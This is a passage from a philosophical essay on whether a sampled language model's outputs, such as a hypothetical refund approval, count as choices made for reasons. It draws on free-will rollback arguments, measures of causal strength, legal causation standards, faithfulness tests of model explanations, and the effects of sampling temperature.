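Schlosser accepts all this and revises the argument so that it relies on a weaker premise. He notes that a probability can be objective without being exact. Alice might be about as likely to lie as not, or considerably more likely to tell the truth, without either likelihood having a precise value. The worry that her choice is a matter of chance is just as strong in those cases. Schlosser therefore replaces van Inwagen's argument with one he calls the chance argument. Its premises are that both options have some objective probability before Alice chooses, and that a choice with an objective probability beforehand cannot be made with free will. The conclusion is that Alice does not choose with free will. Schlosser supports the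 first premise by arguing that reasons could not influence an undetermined choice by degrees unless the options had objective probabilities, so he does not need replays to support it.

### Replaying a model

Nobody can rewind the universe, and Buchak says that we could never test van Inwagen's first premise. For a language model, we can run such a test in a few minutes by resampling. If the refund model answers the request 10,000 times, the share of approvals will almost certainly fall between 78% and 82%.

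Buchak argues that the law of large numbers applies to coins because a coin has a definite probability of landing heads, whereas Alice may contain no mechanism that behaves as if chance governed it. Her argument doesn't apply to the model, because a sampler is such a mechanism and draws only according to the softmax probabilities. The model's choices therefore satisfy the first two premises by construction, and only the third, that a definite probability excludes freedom, remains in dispute.

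*A New Role for Rollbacks* argues for that premise from fixed probabilities, so its argument applies directly to models. It compares a series of choices to a picture made of pixels. If an artist could freely have chosen a different colour for every pixel, she could also have made a picture with a very different mix of colours. Likewise, if Alice can really do otherwise in each replay, she should also be able to produce a very different share of lies overall. But with a fixed probability and enough replays, a very different share is almost impossible. For the refund model, the chance that fewer than 700 of 1,000 replays end in approval is below one in a trillion. The paper concludes that Alice's ability to do otherwise on any one occasion is not the kind that free will requires.

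The paper considers a counterexample from Randolph Clarke, in which someone must press a red button 60 times and a blue one 40 times. She cannot change the totals, but she seems free at each press. The paper replies that the rule about totals comes from outside, whereas the overall share in the replays comes entirely from the individual choices. That distinction is fair, but it establishes much less about reasons, because the model's sensitivity to the bereavement shows up in the share of approvals. If the bereavement were not mentioned, the share would settle at 60%.

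Some libertarians answer the third premise with a view like O'Connor's, on which the person herself settles which option she takes. Schlosser finds this credible but objects that it assumes a power of control without explaining why that power is control. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, argue that any control that can keep free actions from being a matter of chance is incompatible with real probabilities for those actions. Even if such a view works for people, it cannot be adapted to a sampled model, because the model's probabilities are real inputs to the software, and once the program has drawn a number, nothing is left for an agent to settle.

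### Control without the power to select

The chance argument is compatible with Alice having some control. Schlosser says that if her reasons cause her to lie, she has control in the sense of being influenced by reasons. She lacks control over which of the open options occurs. Similarly, the refund model's approvals respond to bereavements, receipts and dates, but nothing in the network selects approval on an occasion when refusal was also possible.

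In *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, Cogley (2015) argues that influence by reasons can give an agent a good deal of control. He describes three businesspeople who each stop to help when they see an assault on the way to an important meeting. Anne was torn between helping and going to the meeting, and when the situation is replayed she helps about half the time. Jan also helps about half the time, although she firmly believes she ought to help and has resolved to do so. Stan has the same convictions as Jan and helps in 978 replays out of 1,000. Cogley argues that Jan has much less control than the other two, because her choices don't match her commitments, while Anne has as much control as an evenly torn person could have. On his view, choosing differently on replay impairs control only when the frequency of each choice doesn't fit the strength of the agent's commitments.

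By this standard, an 80% approval rate is neither good nor bad in itself. If the company's policy leaves room for compassion and the case is close, a careful decision-maker might also give divided results. If the policy clearly entitles the customer to a refund, and the model says so whenever anyone asks but refuses a fifth of such requests, it resembles Jan. The comparison needs evidence of the model's commitments that is separate from its decisions, because otherwise any distribution would fit. An experimenter could ask the model many times which decision is right and compare the answers with how often it makes that decision. This would be only rough evidence, because the answers are samples too.

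Cogley concedes that Anne cannot select which alternative she will pursue, but he accepts the philosopher Robert Kane's point that she will decide for reasons either way. She would stop out of sympathy for the victim or walk on for the sake of her career. The same could hold for a model. One run might approve because of the bereavement, and another might refuse because the order was late. Chance would then determine which reason the model acts on, but the model would act for a reason in both cases.

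Pruss (2022) questions whether replays can be evidence against control. The possible results cannot all count against it, because if every result would lower our confidence in the agent's control, we should lower it before looking. He argues that if some results count against control, the result van Inwagen relies on must be neutral or count in favour of control. The argument matters most for Alice, because we do not know her inner workings, whereas we already know why a model's replays differ.

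### Acting for a reason without free will

Van Inwagen's conclusion is about free will. He does not claim that Alice had no reason to lie, and whenever she lies in a replay, she presumably does so for whatever reason she had. To reach the no-choice view from his argument, we would also have to assume that only free agents act for reasons.

Shabo's definition in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* shows how much requiring free will would add. An agent exercises free will if she acts voluntarily and intentionally, if there was an alternative she would also have taken voluntarily and intentionally, and if she exercises an ability to select between the two. The third condition is the demanding one. If free will requires more than one possible future, as Shabo assumes, a refund program with a fixed rule never meets that condition. Yet the flip test easily identifies the rule's grounds for approving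 an order.

Shabo's own argument distinguishes acting for reasons from having free will. Clara can accept a bet by turning a key. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a device in her head that has an even chance of activating. If it activates, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and makes accepting and declining equally likely. If it doesn't, she deliberates normally, and by coincidence the two options are again equally likely. In replays, she accepts about half the time whether or not the device activates. Shabo argues that which option wins is no more up to her when the device stays off than when it activates, and that both cases are like a randomizing machine selecting a red or a white light. Shabo still allows that Clara's choice rests on her reasons when the device stays off, though not when it activates. But even when it stays off, her acting on one set of reasons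 does not make it up to her which set prevails.

Ordinary sampling differs from the device, which overrides the effect of her deliberation. An equivalent device for refunds would approve 80% of requests regardless of their content. Our customer would have the same chance of approval as with the real model, but deleting the bereavement from the request would not change that chance. Ordinary sampling uses the probabilities that the network computed from the request, so deleting the bereavement lowers the chance of approval. The two systems can therefore approve the same request at the same rate, although the bereavement could be a motivating reason only for the real model.

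If the system makes a choice at all, that choice belongs to the network and the sampler together, as Alice's choice belongs to Alice and not to some part of her brain. A defender of the no-choice view might object that the network only produces a list of probabilities, and that a separate piece of software, which has no information about refunds, makes the choice using a random number. But the network alone never approves or refuses anything, and the company deploys it together with the sampler. Moving the random number generator inside the network would not change what the system responds to.

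### Keshet on sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, states the no-choice view for language models. He mainly argues that models cannot be morally responsible for what they produce. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an act, which in turn requires intrinsic intentionality (thoughts that are about something for the thinker itself) and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. In his view, language models have neither. He also claims that reasons do not guide their outputs.

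Keshet illustrates intentionality with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. He calls this derived intentionality and thinks a model's outputs are like the reading. By contrast, someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought that means something to her.

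Because sampling can produce different replies to the same prompt, the model may seem to choose among alternatives. Keshet answers that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Drawing from a distribution is not weighing options or endorsing one of them. This is correct, and it agrees with van Inwagen and Shabo that chance does not give anyone the power to select. But it shows only that randomness cannot create a choice. To support the no-choice view, Keshet would have to show that randomness destroys a choice, and the paper gives no argument for that.

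His case would be the same without any randomness. He lists greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, among the ways models generate text, and he does not think it makes a model an agent. He also says that free will does not depend on indeterminism and that his account is compatible with the view that determined agents can be free if they respond to reasons in the right way. His case therefore depends entirely on his claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot own their actions.

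He supports that claim partly by arguing that models learn to predict the next token of human text, that their competence therefore consists in statistical regularities, and that sampling plays no role until training is over. That describes only the first stage of training. Developers then usually train models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples whole replies and the training makes the better ones more likely. Training therefore also rewards decisions for their quality, though this does not show that a model understands anything.

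Keshet's other evidence is that a model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. Resampling can measure how often this happens, and people are also inconsistent to varying degrees. Behaviour governed by statistical correlations can also respond to reasons, though Keshet contrasts the two. A model whose approval rate follows the meaning of the customer's remark, whatever its wording, responds to something that counts in favour of a refund, and does so through learned statistics.

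An agent can also act for a reason without being responsible for the act. A toddler who hides under the table because a dog is barking has a motivating reason, but nobody would hold her to account for a commitment. On Keshet's terms, she has a fear that is about the dog for her. If a motivating reason requires that much, and if he is right that a model has nothing of the kind, then the bereavement was the model's reason only in the derived sense in which a thermometer reading is about the temperature. The same would be true if the model had approved with certainty.

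## How large a shift in probability counts as being moved

Suppose a sampled model can act for reasons and treats a customer's bereavement as grounds for a refund. If mentioning the death raises the probability of approval from 60% to 80%, most people would probably agree that the bereavement moved the model. They would hesitate if the probability rose only to 60.01%. A cut-off could separate the two cases, but there are several ways to measure a shift, and a shift that is large on one measure may be small on another.

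### One mention in three requests

Suppose customers mention a bereavement in three kinds of request. The model approves the ordinary request 60% of the time without the mention and 80% of the time with it. In the late request, a customer wants to return a coat she bought over a year ago, and the mention raises the approval rate from 1% to 4%. In the easy request, the order is four days old and the only problem is a missing order number, and the mention raises the approval rate from 98% to 99.5%.

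| Measure | Ordinary (0.60 to 0.80) | Late (0.01 to 0.04) | Easy (0.98 to 0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 20 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of probabilities | 1.33 | 4 | 1.015 |
| Ratio of odds | about 2.7 | about 4.1 | about 4.1 |
| Difference in log-odds | about 1.0 | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.015 to 0.020 |

The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. For the ordinary request, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a ratio of about 2.7. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in log-odds. The ranges in the last row come from Tian and Pearl's limits on the probability that the model would not have approved without the mention.

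Under the most lenient rule, any rise in probability counts as being moved. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, allows that one thing may cause another even if it raises the other's probability only from 0% to 0.1%. All three requests count under this rule, but so does the misspelling that raised approval from 60% to 61%.

Lewis required the chance without the cause to be lower by a large factor, which doesn't set an exact threshold. If a factor of four is enough, the late request passes and the other two fail. If the factor must be about 29, as in Lewis's example of 88% against 3%, all three fail.

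Definite figures do not produce agreement either:

- If the probability must at least double, only the late request passes.
- If it must rise by ten points, a cut-off that some experimenters use to select questions in which a planted hint matters, only the ordinary request passes.
- If the odds must at least triple, which is a rise of 1.1 in the log-odds, the late and easy requests pass and the ordinary one fails.
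- If the probability of necessity must exceed one half, only the late request passes. The ordinary request cannot pass, whether we reuse the sampling noise or draw again, because the probabilities allow no more than one half.

The ordinary request passes only the ten-point rule and the rule with no minimum, even though it looked like the clearest case of a model being moved. Choosing different thresholds would not solve this, because the measures rank the requests differently. The ordinary request has the largest shift in points but the smallest in log-odds, and the late request has the largest ratio.

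### What each measure tells us

Philosophers faced this problem when they tried to measure how strong a cause is. Fitelson and Hitchcock (2011), in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength*, survey the proposals and try to identify what each one measures. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, compares seven and recommends the difference in probability as the default when the aim is to find how much an intervention on the cause changes the effect.

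For a company the appeal of the difference is obvious, since it gives the number of extra refunds. A thousand ordinary requests with the mention produce 200 more approvals than a thousand without it, while a thousand late requests produce only 30 more. Sprenger adds two formal arguments. The first is that the difference behaves sensibly along a chain. In the earlier example of a model that reasons in writing, the bereavement raised the chance of reasoning from it from 0 to 0.30, and reasoning from it raised the chance of approval from 0.60 to 1. Multiplying the two differences gives

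$$0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$$

which is exactly the overall rise, from 0.60 to 0.72. A chain is therefore never stronger than its weakest link. The other argument concerns outcomes that exclude one another. If the mention raises the probability of a full refund by 15 points and of store credit by 5, it raises the probability of one or the other by 20. Sprenger proves that, given some general assumptions about difference-making, only a difference measure has this kind of additivity.

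He also explains why the effect's rate when the cause is present should be compared with its rate when the cause is absent, rather than with its overall rate, as Suppes did. The overall rate depends on how common the cause is. Suppose a model approves 80% of the time with the mention and 60% without it. If half the test runs include the mention, the overall approval rate is 70%, and the rate with the mention is 10 points higher. If nine in ten include it, the overall rate is 78%, and the difference is only 2 points, even though the experimenter has changed only the allocation of runs and not the model.

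Sprenger's main objection to ratios is that they stay the same when something irrelevant is added to the effect. Rain in New York raises the probability that umbrella sales there go up, and it raises the probability of "umbrella sales go up *and* Barcelona win their next match" by the same factor, although it has nothing to do with the match. In medicine, he warns, a ratio could make a painkiller look just as effective against headache and high cholesterol together as against headache alone.

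The objection is weaker for motives. Suppose that one approval in ten opens with "Good news", whatever the customer wrote. Mentioning the bereavement raises the probability of an approval that opens this way from 6% to 8%. This is a rise of 2 points, compared with 20 for approvals in general, but the ratio is 1.33 in both cases. It would be odd to conclude that the bereavement had less influence on the model because we described the reply in more detail. Defining the outcome as the choice, however the model words it, removes most of this difficulty. But anyone who uses a cut-off in points has to define the outcome this way first, because a narrow enough description will bring any shift below the cut-off.

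Another drawback of ratios is that they depend on which choice we look at. Mentioning the bereavement makes approval a third more likely and refusal half as likely. A rule requiring a factor of two would imply that the mention moved the model away from refusing but not towards approving, although these are the same change. Differences in percentage points and in log-odds avoid this because both give shifts of equal size for approval and refusal.

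Log-odds come closest to measuring how strongly a consideration pushes. Fitelson and Hitchcock give the component forces on a body and the weights in a neural network as natural examples of causal strengths. Softmax is similar, because contributions to the logit gap add together as forces along a line do. A push of 1.0 raises a probability of 60% to about 80%, but 1% only to 2.7% and 98% only to 99.3%. The last two changes are small in percentage points because the model was already nearly certain what to do. On this measure the easy request involves a stronger push than the ordinary one, which seems right if several good reasons can all move someone who hardly needed the last of them. However, a real network need not add the same amount in every context, so the comparison with forces is an idealisation. The measure also magnifies shifts that make almost no practical difference. A rise from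 99.99% to 99.999% multiplies the odds by ten but produces only nine extra approvals per 100,000 requests.

The probability of necessity tells us how often the mention was decisive among the approvals. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure that looks at the refusals instead:

$$\frac{P(A\mid R)-P(A\mid \text{not-}R)}{1-P(A\mid \text{not-}R)}$$

If the mention never turns an approval into a refusal, this is the share of would-be refusals that it turns into approvals. The share is 0.75 for the easy request and about 0.03 for the late one. The model would almost always have approved the easy request without the mention, but in the rare runs where it would have refused, the mention usually changed the outcome. The late request was usually refused even with the mention, but when the model did approve it, it probably would have refused without the mention.

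Sprenger discusses one measure that uses only the probability of the effect given the cause, without comparing it to the probability of the effect absent the cause. In his example, an assassin poisons a king's wine while a second assassin waits to shoot the king if he does not drink. The king drinks and dies. The poison made almost no difference to his chance of dying, but it was almost sufficient to kill him. Sprenger classes this as a measure of sufficiency and keeps the difference in probability as his default, though he grants that people speak of causal strength in several senses and that his argument covers only one. Another sense may well matter for motivation, since a consideration can move an agent who would have done the same thing without it.

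### Where the law draws the line

Courts have not settled on a single threshold for how much a motive or a risk must contribute before someone is liable. The usual rule in American law is but-for causation, which works like the flip test. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. A harm can have several but-for causes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a car crash that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn.

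The rule is harder to apply when an employer had mixed motives. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had held back Ann Hopkins's promotion to partner. Some partners had complained about how she treated staff, and some had made remarks based on stereotypes about women. Four justices concluded that once she showed that her sex played a motivating part, the firm could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

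Congress went further in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(m), an employer breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor" in a decision, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway still loses the case, but under § 2000e-5(g)(2)(B) the court cannot award damages or order it to hire or reinstate the claimant. The court can declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop and make it pay legal fees.

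A decision is unlawful if the motive played a part in it, but compensation requires that the motive was decisive. Other claims have only the stricter threshold. The Supreme Court required but-for causation for age discrimination in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), and for retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

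The statute gives no figure for how large a part a motivating factor must play, but courts in injury cases sometimes use one. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a federal appeals court considered whether Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused limb defects in two children. The claimants had to show that it more likely than not had. Because these defects occur in about one birth in a thousand, the court reasoned that the claimants needed evidence of a rate above two in a thousand births among women who took the drug.

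The arithmetic is the same as for the lower limit on the probability of necessity. If a drug doubles a risk, half of the cases among those who took it are in excess of the number we would otherwise expect, and if it more than doubles the risk, more than half are. The late request meets this standard comfortably and the ordinary one does not. Doubling guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half, but the probability can also be that high after a smaller rise. A court that rejects every claim below a doubling therefore treats the lowest possible probability as the true one. For example, if a consideration raises approval from 30% to 50%, the ratio is only 1.67, but the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.

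The UK Supreme Court declined to require a doubling of risk in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Asbestos at a factory had raised a worker's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, by 18%. The court held the employer liable under a special rule for this disease that requires only a material increase in risk. Scientists could not determine which source of asbestos had caused the cancer, so claimants who had to prove the source would often have had no remedy. Single-token approvals pose a similar problem, because nothing in the network's processing distinguishes the approvals that would not have occurred without the mention from the others.

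These thresholds differ because the courts and Congress were deciding different things, such as whether to condemn a decision, whether to compensate someone and who should lose when the evidence is uncertain. The difference doesn't imply that a motive moves an employer in one kind of case but not in another.

### Being moved as a matter of degree

We could drop the cut-off and say that considerations move a model to different degrees. People seem to judge causes this way. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, accepted for a 2026 philosophy of science conference) reviews the psychological evidence. In one study it cites, people rated the events that led to an outcome, and gave higher ratings to events that had added more to its probability. In another, some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so the ratings did not just express doubt.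 Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, also defends a graded notion of causation and thinks much of our everyday thought depends on it.

Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, replies that there are at least two equally good ways to measure a contribution, and that they conflict. Her example is a dish made with black beans, though any kind of bean would do. The dish also needs a little cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that contributions don't come in degrees.

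The refund requests raise the same conflict. When a bereavement is mentioned, approval is far more likely for an ordinary request (80%) than for a late one (4%), so by closeness to sufficiency the bereavement contributed more to the ordinary approval. By closeness to necessity, it contributed more to the late one. Illari and colleagues accept that such conflicts arise but deny that degrees need a unique measure to be useful. This seems right for practical purposes. A company can report that the mention raises the approval rate by 20 points for ordinary requests and quadruples it for late ones, without combining the two figures into a single score.

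The disagreement matters less than it appears to for whether the bereavement was a reason at all. On Sartorio's account, a cause is anything that makes some contribution, however small, and on a graded account a small contribution is still a contribution. Either way, whether a consideration moved the model depends on whether the model treats it as favouring the choice and whether it raises the choice's probability for that reason, so even a tiny shift can count. But citing a consideration that added a hundredth of a point would be a misleading answer to "Why did the model approve?", because people who ask that usually want the considerations that mattered most.

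The stability of a shift may be a better guide than its size. Lewis made a related point in his postscripts when he asked why causing a death is not always killing. Writing a strong job reference might lead, through a chain of moves and marriages, to the birth and eventual death of people who would otherwise never have lived, but almost any difference in circumstances would have changed that outcome. Shooting someone at close range causes death in nearly any circumstances. Lewis called the first kind of dependence sensitive and the second insensitive, and treated the distinction as a matter of degree. Similarly, a three-point rise that persists when an experimenter rewords the request, reorders its sentences and changes the product is better evidence of a reason than a ten-point rise that disappears when she moves a comma.

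### From flips to graded shifts in tests of explanations

Researchers who test models' explanations of their own decisions have moved from a yes-or-no standard towards a graded one. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer, so a test needs to identify which features of the input had an influence. A 2023 method by Atanasova and colleagues inserts a word into the input and checks whether the model's top answer changes. If it does, the explanation should mention the word.

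*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in this method. First, a change in the top answer is a poor measure of influence. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the top answer, so the inserted word counts as relevant. One that raises it from 1% to 49% may leave the top answer the same, so the word counts as irrelevant, although the shift is 24 times as large. Second, a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation then omits no relevant words.

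They replaced the flip with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

With two options, this is the absolute difference in percentage points. They then calculated the correlation, across many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A score of 1 would mean that mentions track influence perfectly, and 0 that the two are uncorrelated. Repeating the input no longer raises the score, because the explanation must also leave out words that made little difference. The score does not require a cut-off for influence, but when mentions are yes-or-no, a model scores highest by mentioning exactly the words whose effect exceeds some level.

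The experiments used Llama 2 models of three sizes, released in 2023, on three tasks: judging whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither; answering multiple-choice commonsense questions; and picking the sentence that violates common sense. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs and had another model filter out the most unnatural results. In one example, the text describes four horses pulling a carriage and the statement calls the horses scrawny. Adding "joyous" to describe the horses shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the model's explanation was that joyous horses are not scrawny.

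When the largest model answered before explaining, the two methods ranked the first two tasks in opposite orders. Its explanations of the multiple-choice answers were the most faithful by the flip method, since they failed to mention a relevant word 24% of the time, compared with 29% for the judgements about statements. But the correlation was higher for the judgements (0.41) than for the multiple-choice answers (0.08). Explanations of the multiple-choice answers mentioned most of the inserted words, including those that had made no difference. A correlation of 0.41 is still modest, and the method counts only whether the inserted word appears, not whether the explanation uses it sensibly.

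The new metric also depends on which measure of strength is used. Siegel and colleagues preferred the total variation distance partly because it gives little weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which rarely affect the answer. That suits a test of which words change answers. But if the mention raises a late request's chance of approval from 1% to 4%, the distance is only 0.03, although most of those approvals depend on the mention.

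Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether graded scores are better. They created pairs of models with different false beliefs that lead to the same answer. For example, one model believes that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer that she is not a singer. An explanation that cites the first belief is faithful to the first model but not to the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would succeed half the time.

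The researchers compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four metrics that alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the graded version did better in all sixteen comparisons. With one metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, the success rate on fact-checking questions rose from under 1% to 82%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a yes-or-no metric often gives both explanations the same score and the researchers counted ties as failures. This put the yes-or-no versions far below chance. Fourteen of the sixteen graded results lie between 43% and 61%, not far from chance. With a second model, the same dots metric scored only 28% on the fact-checking questions. Graded measurement removes an obvious error but does not by itself produce a reliable test of explanations.

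### How many runs it takes to detect a shift

Siegel and colleagues could read the probabilities directly from the model because each answer was a single label. When a choice covers many possible replies, or follows a long chain of thought, an experimenter has to estimate its probability by resampling. Small shifts may then go unnoticed, whether or not they count as moving the model.

The standard calculation fixes two error rates. At the 5% level, if the mention has no effect, the experiment will wrongly report one 5% of the time. At 80% power, if there is an effect of a given size, the experiment will detect it 80% of the time. The number of runs needed for each version of the prompt is then roughly

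$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the choice with and without the consideration. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

| Shift in approval | Runs needed per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.80 | about 80 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | about 420 |
| 0.98 to 0.995 | about 860 |
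| 0.60 to 0.65 | about 1,470 |
| 0.60 to 0.61 | about 37,500 |

The formula is only a rough guide for the late and easy requests, because one outcome is so rare that an experiment of this size would produce it only four or five times in one of the conditions. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift a quarter as large takes roughly sixteen times as many. For Juan, whose wish to impress his date raised the chance of a donation from 0.8 to 0.8001, the formula gives about 250 million replays with that wish and as many without it.

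Failing to detect a shift is therefore weak evidence that a consideration played no part. An experiment with 80 runs per prompt would miss a true rise from 60% to 65% about nine times in ten. Detecting a shift also doesn't show that it is large. Almost any change to a prompt alters the logits a little, so with enough runs nearly every sentence in a request, and most misspellings, would have a statistically significant effect. If an experimenter counted any rise at all, the number of runs would in effect determine which considerations she classed as reasons.

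Reporting the estimated shift with its margin of error is more informative. After 1,000 runs of each version of the ordinary request, the 95% margin is about four points either way, so a measured rise of 20 points means a true rise of roughly 16 to 24. For a company with a ten-point cut-off, that whole range is above the cut-off. A 15-point cut-off would require about 1,250 runs per prompt at the same error rates, because the experiment would have to distinguish 20 from 15 instead of 20 from zero.

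## How sampling temperature changes the verdict

Every approval rate in the refund example so far assumes a temperature of 1. If the company changes the temperature, the network still computes the same logits for the same prompt, but the approval rates change, and so does the bereavement's effect on them. A rule that requires a rise of at least 15 points can therefore count the bereavement as the model's reason at one temperature and not at another.

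### Two requests at five temperatures

In each of two example requests, mentioning the bereavement adds 1.0 to the logit gap in favour of approval. In the familiar request, the gap goes from 0.4 to 1.4, so the model leans towards approval even without the mention. In the other, the gap goes from −0.4 to 0.6, so the model leans towards refusal unless the customer mentions the death. Sampling divides each gap by the temperature before converting it to a probability.

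| Temperature | Gap 0.4 to 1.4 | Rise in points | Gap −0.4 to 0.6 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% to 100% | 0 | 0% to 100% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 88% to 99.9% | 12 | 12% to 95% | 83 |
| 0.5 | 69% to 94% | 25 | 31% to 77% | 46 |
| 1 | 60% to 80% | 20 | 40% to 65% | 24 |
| 2 | 55% to 67% | 12 | 45% to 57% | 12 |

At a temperature of zero, the flip test again gives definite answers: the bereavement was the reason for the second approval and played no part in the first. But mentioning the bereavement added the same amount to the gap in both requests, and the test detects only whether the gap crossed zero.

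High temperatures have the opposite effect, because they push every approval rate towards 50%. At a temperature of 10, the mention raises the rate by only 2.5 points in either request. In general, as the temperature increases, the rise approaches the added logit divided by four times the temperature, so a high enough temperature will hide the effect of any reason.

Between these extremes, the shift can rise and then fall as the temperature goes up. For the second request it only shrinks. For the first it grows from nothing to a peak of about 25 points near a temperature of 0.5, then shrinks. At low temperatures the model approves the first request nearly every time even without the bereavement, so mentioning it can't raise the approval rate much. Under the 15-point rule, the bereavement therefore counts as a reason for approving the first request at 0.5 and 1, but not at 0.2 or 2.

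The shift peaks at a higher temperature when the decision is more one-sided. The late refund request for a year-old coat was approved 1% of the time without the mention and 4% of the time with it. Doubling the temperature to 2 makes those rates about 9% and 17%, so the mention raises approval by 8 points instead of 3.

### Recovering the weight from a single token

The log-odds of approval are easier to work with than the percentages. If the gap is $d$ without the consideration and $d+w$ with it, the shift in log-odds at temperature $T$ is

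$$\frac{d+w}{T}-\frac{d}{T}=\frac{w}{T}$$

The starting gap cancels out, so in both requests the shift is 5 at temperature 0.2 and 0.5 at temperature 2. Multiplying the shift by the temperature gives 1.0 each time, so an experimenter who knows the temperature can recover the consideration's weight, $w$, from samples at any positive temperature. This is much harder at some temperatures than at others. At 0.2, the model refuses the first request about once in 1,100 runs when the customer mentions the death, so a thousand runs may contain no refusals.

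Anyone with access to a model's logits can get the probability of each answer without sampling. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labels the two options in a moral dilemma "1" and "2", so that the first token determines the choice. For Llama 4, the researchers read the probability of each option from one pass through the network.

Sampled answers match the temperature effects calculated from logits fairly well. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used logits to calculate how OpenAI models' moral ratings would change with temperature, then sampled 50 answers at each of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 from some of the smaller models. The samples agreed well with the calculated curves. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) instead inferred the temperature by comparing the frequency of yes and no answers with the logits.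 For answers sampled at a temperature setting of 1, it estimated 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen.

### Replies of more than one token

The formula fails when a consideration acts through an intermediate step. Suppose the model first writes one token that sets a lenient or strict approach, then writes its decision. The logit gap in favour of leniency is 0 without the bereavement and 1 with it. The logit gap in favour of approval is +1 under a lenient approach and −1 under a strict one.

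Without the mention, the approval rate is 50% at every temperature, because the two approaches are equally likely and their effects cancel out. With the mention, let $q$ be the probability that a gap of 1 produces, $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$. The model takes the lenient approach with probability $q$ and then approves with probability $q$, or it takes the strict approach with probability $1-q$ and then approves with probability $1-q$. The total is

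$$P(\text{approve}) = q^2+(1-q)^2$$

| Temperature | Approval with the mention | Shift in log-odds | Shift multiplied by temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 98.7% | 4.31 | 0.86 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 roughly triples the shift instead of doubling it, because lowering the temperature makes the bereavement more likely to produce leniency and also makes leniency more likely to produce approval. An experimenter who treated the whole reply as one token would infer a different weight at each temperature, even though the network is the same.

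Software applies the temperature to each token separately, which *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls "myopic". Tempering a whole reply would mean raising the probability of every complete text to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one, which would require a sum over all possible texts. The two procedures give different probabilities even for the next token because tempering the whole text takes account of everything that could follow, as *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) explains.

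Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that for a single draw, raising the temperature always spreads out the probabilities. They give a model with two yes-or-no tokens for which this fails. The second token is almost certain after one value of the first and nearly even after the other. Over part of the temperature range, cooling makes the nearly even case more likely, so the replies become more varied.

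Wording causes a different problem and can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that without the mention of the death, the model has one way to approve and one way to refuse, each with a probability of 50%. With the mention, it has ten sympathetic openings that lead to approval, at 6% each, and one way to refuse, at 40%. At a temperature of 1, the mention raises the approval rate from 50% to 60%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the ten openings have a combined weight of 0.036 against 0.16 for refusal, and the mention lowers the approval rate from 50% to 18%. On the probability-raising view, the death now counts against a refund. Tempering the whole reply would not help, because it also favours the most probable text, and the probability of the most likely choice may be split among many wordings.

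### Dropping improbable options

Top-p sampling can make a small shift disappear. Suppose the company samples at a temperature of 1 and keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. For the late request, refusal has a probability of 99% without the mention of the bereavement and 96% with it. Refusal alone reaches the threshold in both cases, so the model always refuses, whether or not the request mentions the bereavement.

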